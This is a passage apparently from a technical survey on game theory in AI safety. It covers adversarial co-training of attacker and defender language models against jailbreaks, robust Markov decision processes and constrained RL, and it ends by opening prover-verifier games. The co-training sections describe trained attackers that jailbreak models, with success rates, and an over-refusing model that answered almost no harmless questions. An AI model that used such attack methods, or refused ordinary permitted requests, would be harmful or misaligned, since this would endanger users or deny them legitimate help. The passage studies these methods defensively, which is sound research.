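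The same problem affects an extension of the theorem. In practice, Self-RedTeam adds rewards for other goals, such as keeping to a required format. Liu and colleagues interpret these goals as limits on the strategies each player may use, and argue that the theorem still applies to the game with these limits. In one of their examples, the defender must not refuse harmless requests, which rules out the always-refuse policy that the third step of the proof needs. The proof would then need another policy that is safe on every prompt and still answers the harmless ones. The purpose of safety training is to find such a policy, so assuming that one exists assumes much of the result.

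Some real models come close to refusing everything. Liu and colleagues tested an alternative training method, LLM-LAT, on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The method cut the success rate of attacks in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 25.9% to 2.3%. But the model also went from answering 92.4% of the harmless but dangerous-looking questions in XSTest to answering only 0.4%.

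### A best reply to every prompt

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, use a stricter kind of equilibrium and give the attacker and defender separate models. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the players' strategies must remain optimal from every point in the game onwards. Here this means two things:

- The defender gives a best reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker doesn't send.
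- The attacker chooses the best prompts for itself, given how the defender will reply.

A two-prompt example shows what the first condition adds. For prompt A, the best reply is a refusal, which earns 0. For prompt B, a helpful reply earns 0.5 and a dangerous one earns −1. Suppose the attacker always sends A and the defender refuses it. If the attacker sent B instead, the defender would reply helpfully 80% of the time and dangerously 20% of the time, earning 0.2 on average.

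This is a Nash equilibrium. The attacker won't switch to B, because that would raise the defender's reward from 0 to 0.2. The defender gains nothing by improving its reply to B, because the attacker never sends B. Yet one in five of its replies to B would be dangerous. The earlier proof treats the defender's reply to each prompt as fixed. Wen and colleagues point out that if replies are random, the proof guarantees safety only on average. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes this defender, because the best reply to B is always the helpful one.

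Their proof of the stronger guarantee considers one prompt at a time:

1. The defender can always refuse or give some other safe reply, so the best average reward for the prompt is at least 0.
2. If the defender sometimes gave a reply that earned less than the maximum, it could raise its average by giving a better one instead. At a subgame-perfect equilibrium, every reply it might give therefore earns the maximum.
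3. The maximum is at least 0, so every reply it might give is safe.

The guarantee doesn't require a zero-sum game, because the argument doesn't depend on the attacker's reward. This is useful for MAGIC, whose attacker also earns a reward for correct formatting. The proof still requires a safe reply to every prompt, a correct judge and a defender that can choose the best reply each time.

Wen and colleagues describe the attacker as moving first. The attacker does take the first turn, but a released model's weights are fixed before the attacker writes a prompt. A subgame-perfect defender loses nothing from this, since it already has a best reply to every prompt. A real network's weights also determine a reply to every prompt, but not always the best one, because training has improved the replies only for prompts used in training and others similar enough to them.

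MAGIC's training doesn't enforce the stricter condition either. It trains one player while the other is frozen, and swaps them every 15 steps. The defender is therefore trained only on prompts from the current attacker, and no reward depends directly on its replies to other prompts. Those other replies distinguish a subgame-perfect equilibrium from an ordinary one.

Wen and colleagues also tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other. The attacker improved at first, then the defender adapted, and the results levelled off, which they interpret as an equilibrium. But this shows only that these two models had stopped making progress against each other, and a different attacker might still find unsafe replies.

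### Different goals for the two players

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that the contest shouldn't be zero-sum. If the attacker gains whenever the defender does badly, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which neither helps the user nor properly refuses a harmful request. The attacker then has little reason to look for more dangerous failures.

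Their system, AdvGame, swaps the players' goals instead of reversing the defender's reward:

| Original request | What earns the defender a reward | What earns the attacker a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Offering safe, related information instead | Getting the defender to comply |
| Harmless | Helping | Getting the defender to avoid the request |

Gibberish no longer benefits either player. The judge also picks the better of two replies, because Paulus and colleagues consider comparisons more reliable than separate scores.

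Liu and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to this game. Its second step assumes that the attacker would switch to any prompt that lowers the defender's reward, but AdvGame's attacker might have no reason to. Paulus and colleagues use a different argument to show that an equilibrium exists. The best reply to a given prompt doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends it, so an ideal defender has one optimal policy whatever the attacker does. The attacker's best strategy then follows from that policy.

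In a zero-sum game, such a policy would make it irrelevant who commits first. Outside zero-sum games, as in Conitzer's example, a leader can gain by committing to something other than its dominant strategy. A defender who commits first might accept a slightly worse reply to one prompt to draw the attacker away from a more damaging prompt. AdvGame doesn't search for such commitments.

The ideal defender also knows more than the trained one. Its best reply depends on the original request and whether that request was harmful, but the trained defender sees only the attacker's rewritten prompt. If a harmful and a harmless request can lead to the same prompt, no single reply is right for both. The trained defender is then like the limited model above, and Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that it has to infer the intent from the prompt.

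Even the ideal defender isn't perfectly safe. AdvGame penalises each model for moving away from its original version, which helps to keep its text readable. With this penalty, the optimal policy satisfies:

new probability of a reply ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Paulus and colleagues set β = 0.1. Suppose the original model is equally likely to give a safe and an unsafe reply, and the safe one earns 1 more. The optimal policy then favours the safe reply by e¹⁰ to 1, or about 22,000 to 1. Unsafe replies become rare but not impossible. Self-RedTeam's training includes a similar penalty, which its theorem leaves out.

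### Taking turns

AdvGame updates both models at every step. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead trains them in alternating turns of ten steps each. During each turn, one model is frozen and acts as the leader, and the other learns to respond to it. Half of each defender batch consists of harmless requests, with a reward for helpful answers, so that the defender doesn't learn to refuse everything.

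Alternating training can cycle, as it did with the linear classifiers of Balcan and colleagues. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiment, the rewards fluctuated but settled after about 500 steps. They also tried turns of one step instead of ten, with three training runs for each version. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded on average 21.8% of the time with ten-step turns and 22.9% with one-step turns, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs.

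The attacker's strength at the start seemed to matter more. The full method first trains the attacker alone against a frozen model. Without this step, the same attacks succeeded against the final defender 32.1% of the time on average, though the runs varied widely. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that a defender easily beats an untrained attacker and then has little left to learn from it. A larger attacker also produced a more robust defender.

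When the rewards settled, the attacker had narrowed to a few ways of framing its requests, so the defender was not necessarily safe against all attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose the version of the defender from the point where the attacker's success levelled off, because further training risked fitting the defender to this narrow range. They also tried two methods for keeping the attacks varied. One mainly changed the wording and the other had almost no effect, so neither produced a real variety of strategies.

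### Safety and helpfulness scores

All four groups trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, as a defender. The table gives its scores before and after co-training. DAN is a collection of attack prompts shared online. For AdvGRPO, the system of Bullwinkel and colleagues, the table shows the defender trained against the larger, 14-billion-parameter attacker.

| System | Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | Successful attacks, DAN | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, XSTest |
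|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 86.4% → 48.9% | 39.0% → 22.2% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 94.8% → 96.0% |
| MAGIC | 70.1% → 19.8% | 32.7% → 4.3% | 99.2% → 96.8% | 94.0% → 94.5% |
| AdvGame | 69.6% → 8.5% | 36.3% → 10.3% | 100.0% → 94.4% | 82.4% → 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO | 85.9% → 21.2% | 39.3% → 24.0% | 99.2% → 88.8% | 95.6% → 93.6% |

Every system made the model much safer with a modest loss of helpfulness, and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed. But the rows can't be ranked fairly, because the groups used different judges. Even before training, the success rate on WildJailbreak ranges from 69.6% to 86.4% for nominally the same model. Differences this large also make it hard to accept the theorems' assumption that the judge is right.

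Comparisons that use a single judge are more reliable. Wen and colleagues tested the released Self-RedTeam model themselves and measured a success rate of 44.2% on WildJailbreak, compared with 19.8% for MAGIC. Paulus and colleagues measured 41.1% for Self-RedTeam and 8.5% for AdvGame. Bullwinkel and colleagues copied the scores for the two rival systems from the AdvGame paper, so their comparison uses more than one judge.

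Results on other models show a clearer trade-off. On Llama 3.1 8B, AdvGame reduced the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 58.6% to 6.4%, but the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests that the model answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. Paulus and colleagues attribute this drop to a weaker attacker, which produced too few convincing harmless prompts for the defender to train on. MAGIC reduced the attack success rate for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 58.3% to 7.6%, but the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 38.1% to 31.0%.

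### How much the trained attacker adds

Three of the groups also measured what happens without a learning attacker, with mixed results. In AdvGame, freezing the attacker raised the attack success rate from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak, but only from 4.7% to 5.1% on HarmBench. Other design choices mattered more. The WildJailbreak rate rose to 30.8% when the judge scored replies separately instead of comparing them, and to 49.5% when the latest versions of the models generated the training text instead of versions with weights averaged over recent steps.

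In MAGIC, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time against a defender trained with a frozen attacker, compared with 19.8% against a co-trained defender. But the defender trained with a frozen attacker answered only 81.2% of the harmless XSTest questions, while the co-trained defender answered 94.5%. Letting the attacker learn therefore seems to have improved the balance between safety and helpfulness more than safety itself.

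With Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5-7B, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 48.9% of the time after co-training, compared with 56.6% after training on fixed prompts. Training on fixed prompts did very slightly better on HarmBench and DAN. Across all these comparisons, the strongest evidence for co-training comes from WildJailbreak, which also supplied the requests that the attackers rewrote during training.

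### Testing the final model

If a judge correctly labels a model's reply unsafe, then either the model isn't at the kind of equilibrium the theorems describe, or another of the theorems' assumptions fails. Attacks from fixed collections still succeeded against all four systems, so by this standard none of them reached a safe equilibrium.

Liu and colleagues, Wen and colleagues, and Paulus and colleagues also used existing attack programs that adapt to the model under test. One of these, PAIR, succeeded on 18.5% of requests against Self-RedTeam, 25.3% against MAGIC and 7.2% against AdvGame, in separate tests with different settings. In single-prompt tests of MAGIC, the most successful program reached 54.7%. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their final defender only on fixed benchmarks.

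Wen et al. and Paulus et al. also tested each defender against the attacker it was trained with. AdvGame's attacker succeeded on 55.6% of requests against the original Qwen2.5-7B but only 11.3% against its co-trained defender. MAGIC's attacker succeeded on 58.0% against the original model and 9.0% against its co-trained defender. An untrained model in the attacker's role did about as well against MAGIC's defender, at 10.5%. Co-training had taught that defender to resist this particular attacker, which no longer had an advantage over an untrained one.

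A more direct test would freeze the final defender and train a new attacker against it. This would match the order of moves after release, when the defender has committed first and an attacker can specialise against it. The main evaluations in the four papers don't include this test. Bullwinkel and colleagues did train attackers against another frozen model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and their results suggest how much the test could reveal. Training raised a 14-billion-parameter attacker's success rate on harmful requests with a single prompt from 23.3% to 79.1%.

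## When can a robust policy ignore whether nature moves first?

In robust reinforcement learning, the attacker is nature and the defender is a policy that acts over many steps, such as one that steers a robot. Nature picks the worst environment for the policy from a range of plausible ones. This section counts reward instead of loss, so the policy maximises and nature minimises. The duality gap is then the attacker-first value minus the defender-first value.

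The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, rewards, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action in each state. A policy's return is its expected total reward, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. If the policy's designer knows the transition probabilities, some policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal, so neither memory nor randomness helps.

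A robust MDP replaces the known probabilities with an uncertainty set, which contains every model the designer considers plausible. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, an introduction to the field, writes the problem as

max over policies π of min over models P in the uncertainty set of R(π, P),

where R is the return. The policy commits first, so this is the defender-first value. The set often comes from data, for example by allowing every model within some distance of the observed frequencies. If it contains the true model with probability 95%, then with at least that probability the policy earns its worst-case return or more. This guarantee holds whether or not the two orders of play agree. Their agreement matters because it usually makes the best policy simpler and much easier to compute.

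### One state and two actions

Suppose the policy chooses once between actions a and b. Each leads either to a good state, which pays 1, or to a bad state, which pays 0. Under model 1, action a leads to the good state and b to the bad one. Under model 2 it is the reverse. The values depend on what nature may choose:

| Nature's options | Deterministic policy commits first | Randomised policy commits first | Nature commits first |
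|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome of each action separately | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 1 or model 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Model 1, model 2 or any blend of them | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the first row, nature sends both actions to the bad state, so the order of moves makes no difference. In the second row, nature has to leave one action good. A policy that moves second takes the good action and gets 1, while a policy that moves first can do no better than choose between the actions by tossing a fair coin.

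In the third row, nature chooses a probability p. Action a leads to the good state with probability p, and b leads to it with probability 1 − p. If nature moves first, it picks p = 1/2, and both actions have an expected reward of 1/2. If nature moves second, an intermediate p gives it no advantage over p = 0 or p = 1, because the expected reward is linear in p and is therefore lowest at one of those endpoints.

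The uncertainty set in the first row is sa-rectangular, meaning that nature chooses the transition probabilities for each state-action pair independently. The sets in the other two rows are s-rectangular, meaning that nature chooses independently for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may be linked. The name comes from the rectangle, in which any allowed width can go with any allowed height. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular.

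With an sa-rectangular set, nature can choose a separate response to each action, which is equivalent to seeing the action before responding. With an s-rectangular set, nature may know the policy's probabilities but can't tailor its response to the action drawn. Grand-Clément therefore connects sa-rectangular sets with games in which players take turns and see each other's moves, and s-rectangular sets with games in which they move at the same time. Randomising helps only with s-rectangular sets, because nature can't respond to the outcome of the draw.

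### What memory adds

Grand-Clément's version of the example repeats the choice forever. After visiting the good or the bad state, the policy returns to the start and chooses again, so each round takes two steps. Suppose γ is 0.9 and nature must pick model 1 or model 2 once and keep it for every round.

If the model is known in advance, a policy can reach the good state every round, for a return of γ/(1 − γ²), or about 4.74. A policy that tosses a coin every round gets half of that, 2.37. A policy with memory needs to toss the coin only once, because the first outcome reveals the model and the policy can take the good action from then on. It loses half a reward in the first round and nothing afterwards, for a return of 4.29. Learning nature's choice during play therefore shrinks the gap from 2.37 to 0.45, which recovers most of the advantage of moving second.

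Memory helps here because nature keeps the same model in every round, so the first outcome is evidence about which model it chose. If nature could change models between rounds, the first outcome would not help predict the second. If nature could blend the models, it would choose p = 1/2, making both actions equally good and leaving nothing to learn. The return would then be 2.37 whichever side moves first, and the policy that tosses a coin every round would be optimal.

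### Solving the game one state at a time

The third row of the table is an instance of a general theorem. If an s-rectangular set is convex and compact, the two orders give the same value, and some stationary policy (one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state) does as well as any policy with memory. That policy may have to randomise, and its probabilities can be irrational even in tiny problems. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states and rewards of 0 and 1, the best stationary policy takes the first action with probability √3 − 1, about 0.73.

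Sion's theorem doesn't give this result directly. The same transition probabilities apply again and again over a long run, so the return bends in ways that violate the theorem's curvature conditions. One of Grand-Clément's proofs instead applies Sion's theorem to a single step. The same idea leads to an algorithm:

1. Suppose we already have a value v(s′) for being in each possible next state s′. The expected payoff of one step from state s is the sum, over actions a and next states s′, of π(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)], where r is the reward.
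2. This payoff is linear in the policy's probabilities and linear in nature's. By Sion's theorem, the order therefore doesn't matter for this one step.
3. The policy can choose its action probabilities separately in each state. Because the set is s-rectangular, nature can also make its best choice in every state, and these choices together form one allowed model.
4. Replace v(s) with the value of the one-step game at s, and repeat.

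Each repetition multiplies the largest error in v by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, the error falls below 1% of its initial size after 44 repetitions. The procedure is a form of dynamic programming, which splits a long problem into one-step problems. At the solution, the policy and the model form a Nash equilibrium, so the robust policy is also optimal for one particular model in the set.

An sa-rectangular set doesn't need to be convex, because the second step works without Sion's theorem. For each action, nature picks the transition probabilities that are worst given v. That choice doesn't depend on how often the policy takes the action, so nature loses nothing by revealing it. The policy then takes the action with the best worst case, and randomising doesn't help. Grand-Clément cautions that nature's choice depends on v, so one model need not be the worst against every policy. Nature has a best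 model to commit to, but that model may not be a dominant strategy.

### When different states share a parameter

The third step of the proof fails if nature's choice in one state restricts its choice in another. Suppose a failed action leads to a second state, where the policy tries the same action once more. Each try of a succeeds with probability p, and each try of b succeeds with probability 1 − p. Success gives a reward of 1, with no discounting. Nature may choose any p from 0 to 1 but must use the same p for both tries.

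If the policy commits first, it tosses a fair coin to choose its action. Nature replies with p = 0 or p = 1, which makes one action certain to fail and the other certain to succeed, so the value is 1/2. If nature commits first, its best choice is p = 1/2, and at least one of the two tries succeeds with probability 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. The gap is 1/4, even though the policy may randomise and nature's set is convex. Because p affects both tries, the success probability of a is 1 − (1 − p)², which doesn't have the curvature that Sion's theorem requires. If nature could set the second try separately, it would make every second try fail, and the first try would be the blended game above, which has value 1/2 in either order.

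Coupled states can also mislead a state-by-state calculation when there is no gap. In an example from Grand-Clément, the policy makes one decision, in state X or state Y, and nature chooses a single p from 0 to 1 for both:

| | First action pays on average | Second action pays on average |
|---|---|---|
| **State X** | 1 − p | −1 |
| **State Y** | 0 | 2p − 1 |

If the start state is known to be X, the policy takes the first action, nature picks p = 1, and the reward is 0. If the start state is known to be Y, the policy again takes the first action and the reward is 0. Solving each state separately therefore gives a value of 0 in every state.

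Now suppose the start is equally likely to be X or Y. The policy can take the first action in X and toss a fair coin in Y. Its expected reward is then 1/2 × (1 − p) + 1/4 × (2p − 1) = 1/4, whatever nature does. The state-by-state calculation misses this because it assumes nature can use p = 1 in X and p = 0 in Y. The best policy also depends on the start, because tossing the coin in Y would risk an expected loss of 1/2 if the policy were certain to start there.

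For general sets, even computing the worst case of one fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément shows this with a map of one-way roads between towns. The traveller makes no decisions and earns 1 on each visit to the home town. Nature chooses only how likely the traveller is to take each road out of a town. These choices are coupled across towns, because the probabilities of arriving in each town must add up to 1, just like the probabilities of leaving it. Nature minimizes the return by keeping the traveller away from home for as long as possible, and the lowest conceivable return comes from a tour that visits every other town once before coming home. Deciding whether nature can push the return that low is the same as deciding whether such a tour exists, which is a classic NP-hard problem.

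### Which sets allow dynamic programming

Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, asked which uncertainty sets permit a state-by-state calculation. They call a set compatible with dynamic programming if such a calculation gives the correct worst case for every stationary policy, whatever the rewards. The test is a condition they call simultaneous solvability. Whatever one-step goal nature has in each state, a single model in the set must be the worst for all these goals at once. The example with X and Y fails the test because nature needs p = 1 for one state and p = 0 for the other.

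They prove that, in general, only s-rectangular and sa-rectangular sets are compatible. Grand-Clément's introduction gives a related result for convex, compact sets when there are at least two states and two actions. Such a set is s-rectangular exactly when, for every choice of rewards and discount factor, a single policy is optimal for every probability distribution over starting states, including random starts like the one between X and Y. These results concern all possible rewards, so a set that isn't rectangular must fail for some rewards, but it may not fail for the rewards in a developer's particular task.

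An important case of this kind is the r-rectangular set, for which Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, showed how to compute an optimal policy. They wanted to model states that depend on common causes. Every transition distribution is a mixture of r underlying distributions, called factors:

P(· | s, a) = u₁(s, a) w₁ + … + uᵣ(s, a) wᵣ.

The weights u are known, and nature picks each factor w independently of the other factors. In the simplest example, two states share one unknown distribution w over next states. The uncertainty set isn't s-rectangular, because nature can't give the two states different distributions. Goyal and Grand-Clement nevertheless prove that if the set is convex and compact, the value is the same whether the policy or nature moves first, and some deterministic policy is optimal.

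The result requires the reward to depend only on the current state and action, not on the next state. Nature can then do damage only by steering the policy towards states with low future value. To do the most damage, it makes each factor put as much weight as possible on those states, wherever the policy currently is. If rewards could depend on the next state, one state might reward moving to X and another might reward moving away from X, and no shared w would be the worst for both.

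The same reasoning limits what these sets can add. If nature can do just as much harm when states must share factors, letting it choose separately in each state doesn't make the worst case worse. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that for any r-rectangular set, some rectangular set containing it gives every stationary policy the same worst case. This weakens the original motivation for r-rectangular sets, that rectangular sets are too pessimistic. In numerical examples, Goyal and Grand-Clément had found that policies from their factor model did better than policies from an s-rectangular set. The two findings are compatible if the rectangular set in those examples was larger than necessary.

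The table compares the sets, all assumed compact.

| Uncertainty set | Same value in both orders? | Must the set be convex? | What kind of policy is needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| sa-rectangular | Yes | No | Deterministic |
| s-rectangular | Yes, if convex | Yes | Possibly randomised; without convexity, possibly with memory |
| r-rectangular, rewards independent of the next state | Yes, if convex | Assumed in the original proof | Deterministic |
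| States coupled in other ways | Not in general | Convexity isn't enough | Possibly randomised and with memory |

### Adding a safety constraint

A gap can return even with an sa-rectangular set if the policy must also meet a safety requirement. In robust constrained reinforcement learning, the policy maximises its worst-case reward while keeping a second quantity above a threshold, also in the worst case. The usual way to handle the requirement is to put a price on violating it. Let V₀ be the policy's worst-case reward, V₁ its worst-case total on the safety measure, and d the threshold. With a price λ of at least 0, called a multiplier, the objective becomes

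V₀ − λ(d − V₁).

Penalizing the policy for falling short of the requirement d creates a second game, between the policy and whoever sets the penalty weight. If the policy commits first, the weight can rise without limit whenever the policy falls short of d, so the policy has to meet the requirement. This is the problem the developer wants to solve. If the weight is set first, the policy only has to do well at that weight. When the environment is known, the two orders give the same value under mild conditions, and many algorithms rely on this.

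Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* that the equality can fail in a robust problem with two states. The work state gives 1 unit of reward per step, and the inspection state adds 1 unit to the safety measure. In the work state, the policy can stay or try to leave. An attempt to leave fails with probability p, which nature chooses between 0.25 and 0.75. From the inspection state, the policy always returns to work. The discount factor is 0.5.

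The worst case for the reward differs from the worst case for the safety total. Nature picks p = 0.25 to lower the reward, since the policy then leaves work as often as possible, and p = 0.75 to lower the safety total, since inspections are then rare. The robust problem evaluates each quantity at its own worst case, even though no single environment has both values of p.

Ma and colleagues illustrate the gap with a threshold of 1, but no stationary policy can guarantee a safety total above 2/9 with these numbers. For a threshold of 0.1, their formulas give the following values:

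| | Policy commits first | Price commits first |
|---|---|---|
| **p between 0.25 and 0.75** | 1.727 | 1.755 |
| **p known to be 0.5** | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The gap is about 0.027, and it disappears when the policy's designer knows p. In that case every step adds 1 unit to either reward or safety, so their discounted totals always sum to 2. The trade-off between them is a straight line, and when the two are weighted equally, all policies are equally good, including the right one.

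With uncertainty, the trade-off between reward and safety is curved. A policy that never tries to leave guarantees a reward of 2 and a safety total of 0, while one that always tries guarantees 1.455 and 0.222. The best policy that meets the safety threshold tries to leave 42% of the time, but it lies below the straight line between these two extremes, so no weight on safety makes it a best response. Below a weight of about 2.45, the best response is never to try to leave, and above that weight it is always to try. At 2.45 both extremes score 1.755, while the 42% policy scores only 1.727.

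A multiplier method raises the weight on the constraint when the policy breaks it, lowers the weight when the policy has room to spare, and improves the policy for the current weight. In this example, such a method can swing between a policy that ignores safety and one that gives up too much reward. An earlier robust method of this type assumed there was no gap. According to Ma and colleagues, a gap rules out the standard argument for convergence but doesn't prove that every multiplier method must fail to converge.

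Randomising over whole policies closes this gap. Suppose one biased coin toss at the start decides whether the system always tries to leave (probability 0.45) or never tries (probability 0.55). If nature can't see the toss, the guaranteed safety total is 0.45 × 0.222 = 0.1 and the guaranteed reward is 1.755. Ma and colleagues mention that another group had proved strong duality for a different set of policies, so whether it holds depends on which policies the designer allows. But a one-time coin toss is a strange way to satisfy a safety requirement, because the system would never visit the inspection state in 55% of deployments and would meet the threshold only on average over deployments.

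### Learning without a price

Ma and colleagues propose an algorithm that works on the policy-first problem directly. Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO) keeps a target for the reward and treats it as one more constraint. At each step it estimates the policy's worst-case reward and safety totals, and then applies one of three rules:

- If the policy breaks a safety constraint by more than a tolerance δ, change the policy to improve that safety total.
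- If it meets the safety constraints but its reward is more than δ below the target, change the policy to improve the reward.
- If it meets all of these conditions, update the reward target to the policy's current reward and keep track of the best policy found so far.

An earlier algorithm, CRPO, also switches between improving reward and repairing constraint violations, but it can oscillate near the boundary and lose track of the best safe policy. RRPO's target is meant to prevent this.

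After T steps, RRPO's expected shortfall in reward compared with the best safe policy is guaranteed to be at most of order 1/√T plus a term proportional to c, and the same bound applies to its constraint violation. Here c is the largest distance between any two models in the uncertainty set, measured as the greatest difference in the probability they assign to any group of next states. Only the first term disappears with more training. In the inspection example c is 0.5, which is large, so the guarantee may be too loose to be useful in the problem that motivated the algorithm. An earlier version of the paper left out the c term, and Ma and colleagues corrected the theorem after a discussion during peer review. They compare RRPO with another group's method, which converges to the exact optimum but needs a number of steps proportional to 1/ε⁴ for an error of ε, compared with 1/ε² for RRPO to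 get within ε of its fixed error.

The theorem also assumes that the algorithm can estimate worst-case returns accurately and that every policy visits every state often enough, even in its worst environment. The second assumption is hard to satisfy in a large environment, though starting each run from a random state can help.

The main experiment uses a four-by-six grid. The agent earns 1 for reaching a target, loses 1 for hitting an obstacle and loses 0.1 for any other move. Its discounted total of collisions and steps off the grid has to stay below 0.2. During training every move works as intended, but in the test the floor is slippery and the agent sometimes slides in an unintended direction. CRPO learned the shortest path, which runs close to the obstacles. RRPO learned a longer path that stays safe when the agent slips. CRPO plans for only one environment, so this is good evidence for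 planning against a range of environments. It doesn't test the argument about the duality gap, because CRPO, like RRPO, doesn't use multipliers. A comparison with a robust multiplier method would be more informative.

### A learned opponent in place of a set

An uncertainty set is difficult to write down when the environment contains other people or machines. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning replaces the set with a second policy, the adversary, which learns to disturb the first. In a driving simulator, for example, the adversary might control the surrounding cars. Both policies act at each step, and the next state depends on both actions.

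With finitely many states and actions, this game is closely related to an s-rectangular problem. Each of the adversary's actions gives one set of transition probabilities for the current state, and randomising over actions gives a weighted average of them. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the corresponding theorem, that such a zero-sum game has the same value whichever player moves first. In practice both players are neural networks, so the theorem applies to the ideal game but not to their training.

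Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, add a safety constraint to a game of this kind. Their motivating example is a car merging into a busy lane. If it merges aggressively, another driver may block it, and if it hesitates, others may speed up. They face the same problem as Ma and colleagues. The adversary that most reduces the reward may not be the one that most harms safety, so a multiplier method can't treat the two as a single opponent.

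Their solution is a fixed, high penalty that applies only when the policy falls short:

max over policies of min over adversaries of: reward − λ × max(0, threshold − safety total).

One adversary now chooses how to attack both quantities together. In the inspection example with λ = 100, the best policy guarantees a safety total of about 0.0983 instead of 0.1, and its worst-case reward rises to slightly above 1.727. Raising λ shrinks the violation roughly in proportion to 1/λ. The ordinary multiplier failed here because it also rewarded the policy for exceeding the threshold, which favored the extreme policies. The new penalty is zero once the policy meets the threshold, so exceeding it earns nothing extra.

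The learner doesn't know how the environment responds to the two players' actions, so it keeps a range of models that fit the data so far. The range narrows as data accumulate. In each episode, the algorithm picks the policy that would do best against its worst adversary if the most favourable of these models were true, which makes the policy explore. It then uses the least favourable models to pick an adversary that looks for weak points in that policy.

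Ganguly and colleagues prove that the average shortfall in worst-case reward per episode and the average constraint violation both approach zero as the number of episodes grows. The violation result is stronger than many similar ones because a safety margin in one episode can't offset a violation in another. However, the shortfall is measured against the worst adversary for each policy, while the violation is measured against the adversary that the algorithm chose for that episode. The bound on the shortfall also contains factors that can grow exponentially with episode length. In their experiments, the algorithm stayed within the constraint almost all the time, unlike its predecessor, which was not designed to handle constraints.

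Wu and colleagues study a different problem, which is that a strong adversary can leave the policy with little to learn. In Walker-Run, a simulation of a two-legged robot, an unrestrained adversary kept knocking the robot into positions from which it couldn't recover. The training data then contained mostly falls and few examples of good running. Their method, RACER, changes the adversary's reward to

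−(policy's reward + R(s)),

where R(s) measures how close the robot is to failing, for example because its torso is too low. The adversary thus loses reward when the robot is already in danger, and it learns to attack mainly when the robot is stable.

In tests on Walker-Run with five random seeds, this adversary led to higher returns and less variation between runs than one that ignored the risk. An adversary that attacked harder when the robot was unstable made training much worse. However, training against the first adversary is no longer a zero-sum game, so the theorem on equal values doesn't cover it even in the finite case. The policy also gets less training against attacks in the states where they do the most harm.

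RACER also changes how the policy estimates its future reward. The underlying learning algorithm trains two estimators, called critics, and uses the lower of their estimates to avoid overestimating the reward. Under attack, the critics' estimates differ more, so the lower one underestimates the reward. RACER therefore penalises the squared difference between the estimates, scaled to their size. With both changes, Wu and colleagues report better performance, robustness and stability than existing methods on a range of simulated control tasks.

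## Why should the verifier commit before the prover?

Outside zero-sum games, as in Conitzer's example, a leader can gain by committing because the commitment changes what the follower wants to do. Some methods for checking the work of AI systems depend on this effect.

### The value of commitment

Suppose a writer sends a report to an editor. The writer can be careful or careless, and the editor can check the report or trust it. In each cell below, the editor's payoff comes first and the writer's second, and both players want high numbers.

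| | Writer is careful | Writer is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Editor trusts** | 3, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Editor checks** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

Checking lowers the editor's payoff by 1 whatever the writer does, so if both choose at once, the editor trusts, the writer is careless, and the editor gets 1. If the editor commits to checking, the writer prefers to be careful, and the editor gets 2. The editor does best by committing to check one report in three. Carelessness then earns the writer 2 on average, the same as care. If the writer chooses care when the two are tied, the editor gets an average of 3 − 1/3, or about 2.67.

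An editor who checks slightly less than a third of the time gets only about 0.67, because the writer switches to being careless. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) finds the same sudden drop in a game like Conitzer's and warns that the drop makes the best commitment hard to compute reliably.

A leader that can randomise never does worse by committing, provided that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. As *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) points out, the leader can always commit to its part of the Nash equilibrium it likes best. A leader that can only commit to a pure strategy has no such guarantee, as the coin game showed.

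### Proofs from an untrusted prover

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) study a game with a similar mix of shared and opposed interests in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. A trusted but weak verifier has to answer a yes-or-no question. A powerful but untrusted prover sends it a message arguing for "yes", whatever the correct answer is.

Suppose the question is whether a maze has a way through, and half of all mazes do. The verifier can't search a maze by itself, but it can follow a path that the prover draws. It could answer "yes" only if the drawing leads from the entrance to the exit without crossing a wall. This rule has two properties that complexity theorists require of a proof system:

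- **Completeness:** if the right answer is "yes", some prover can always convince the verifier.
- **Soundness:** if the right answer is "no", no prover can convince the verifier.

Completeness requires only one helpful prover, while soundness has to hold against every possible prover.

Let v(answer | x, z) be the probability that the verifier gives to an answer after seeing the problem x and the message z. The two players minimise different losses:

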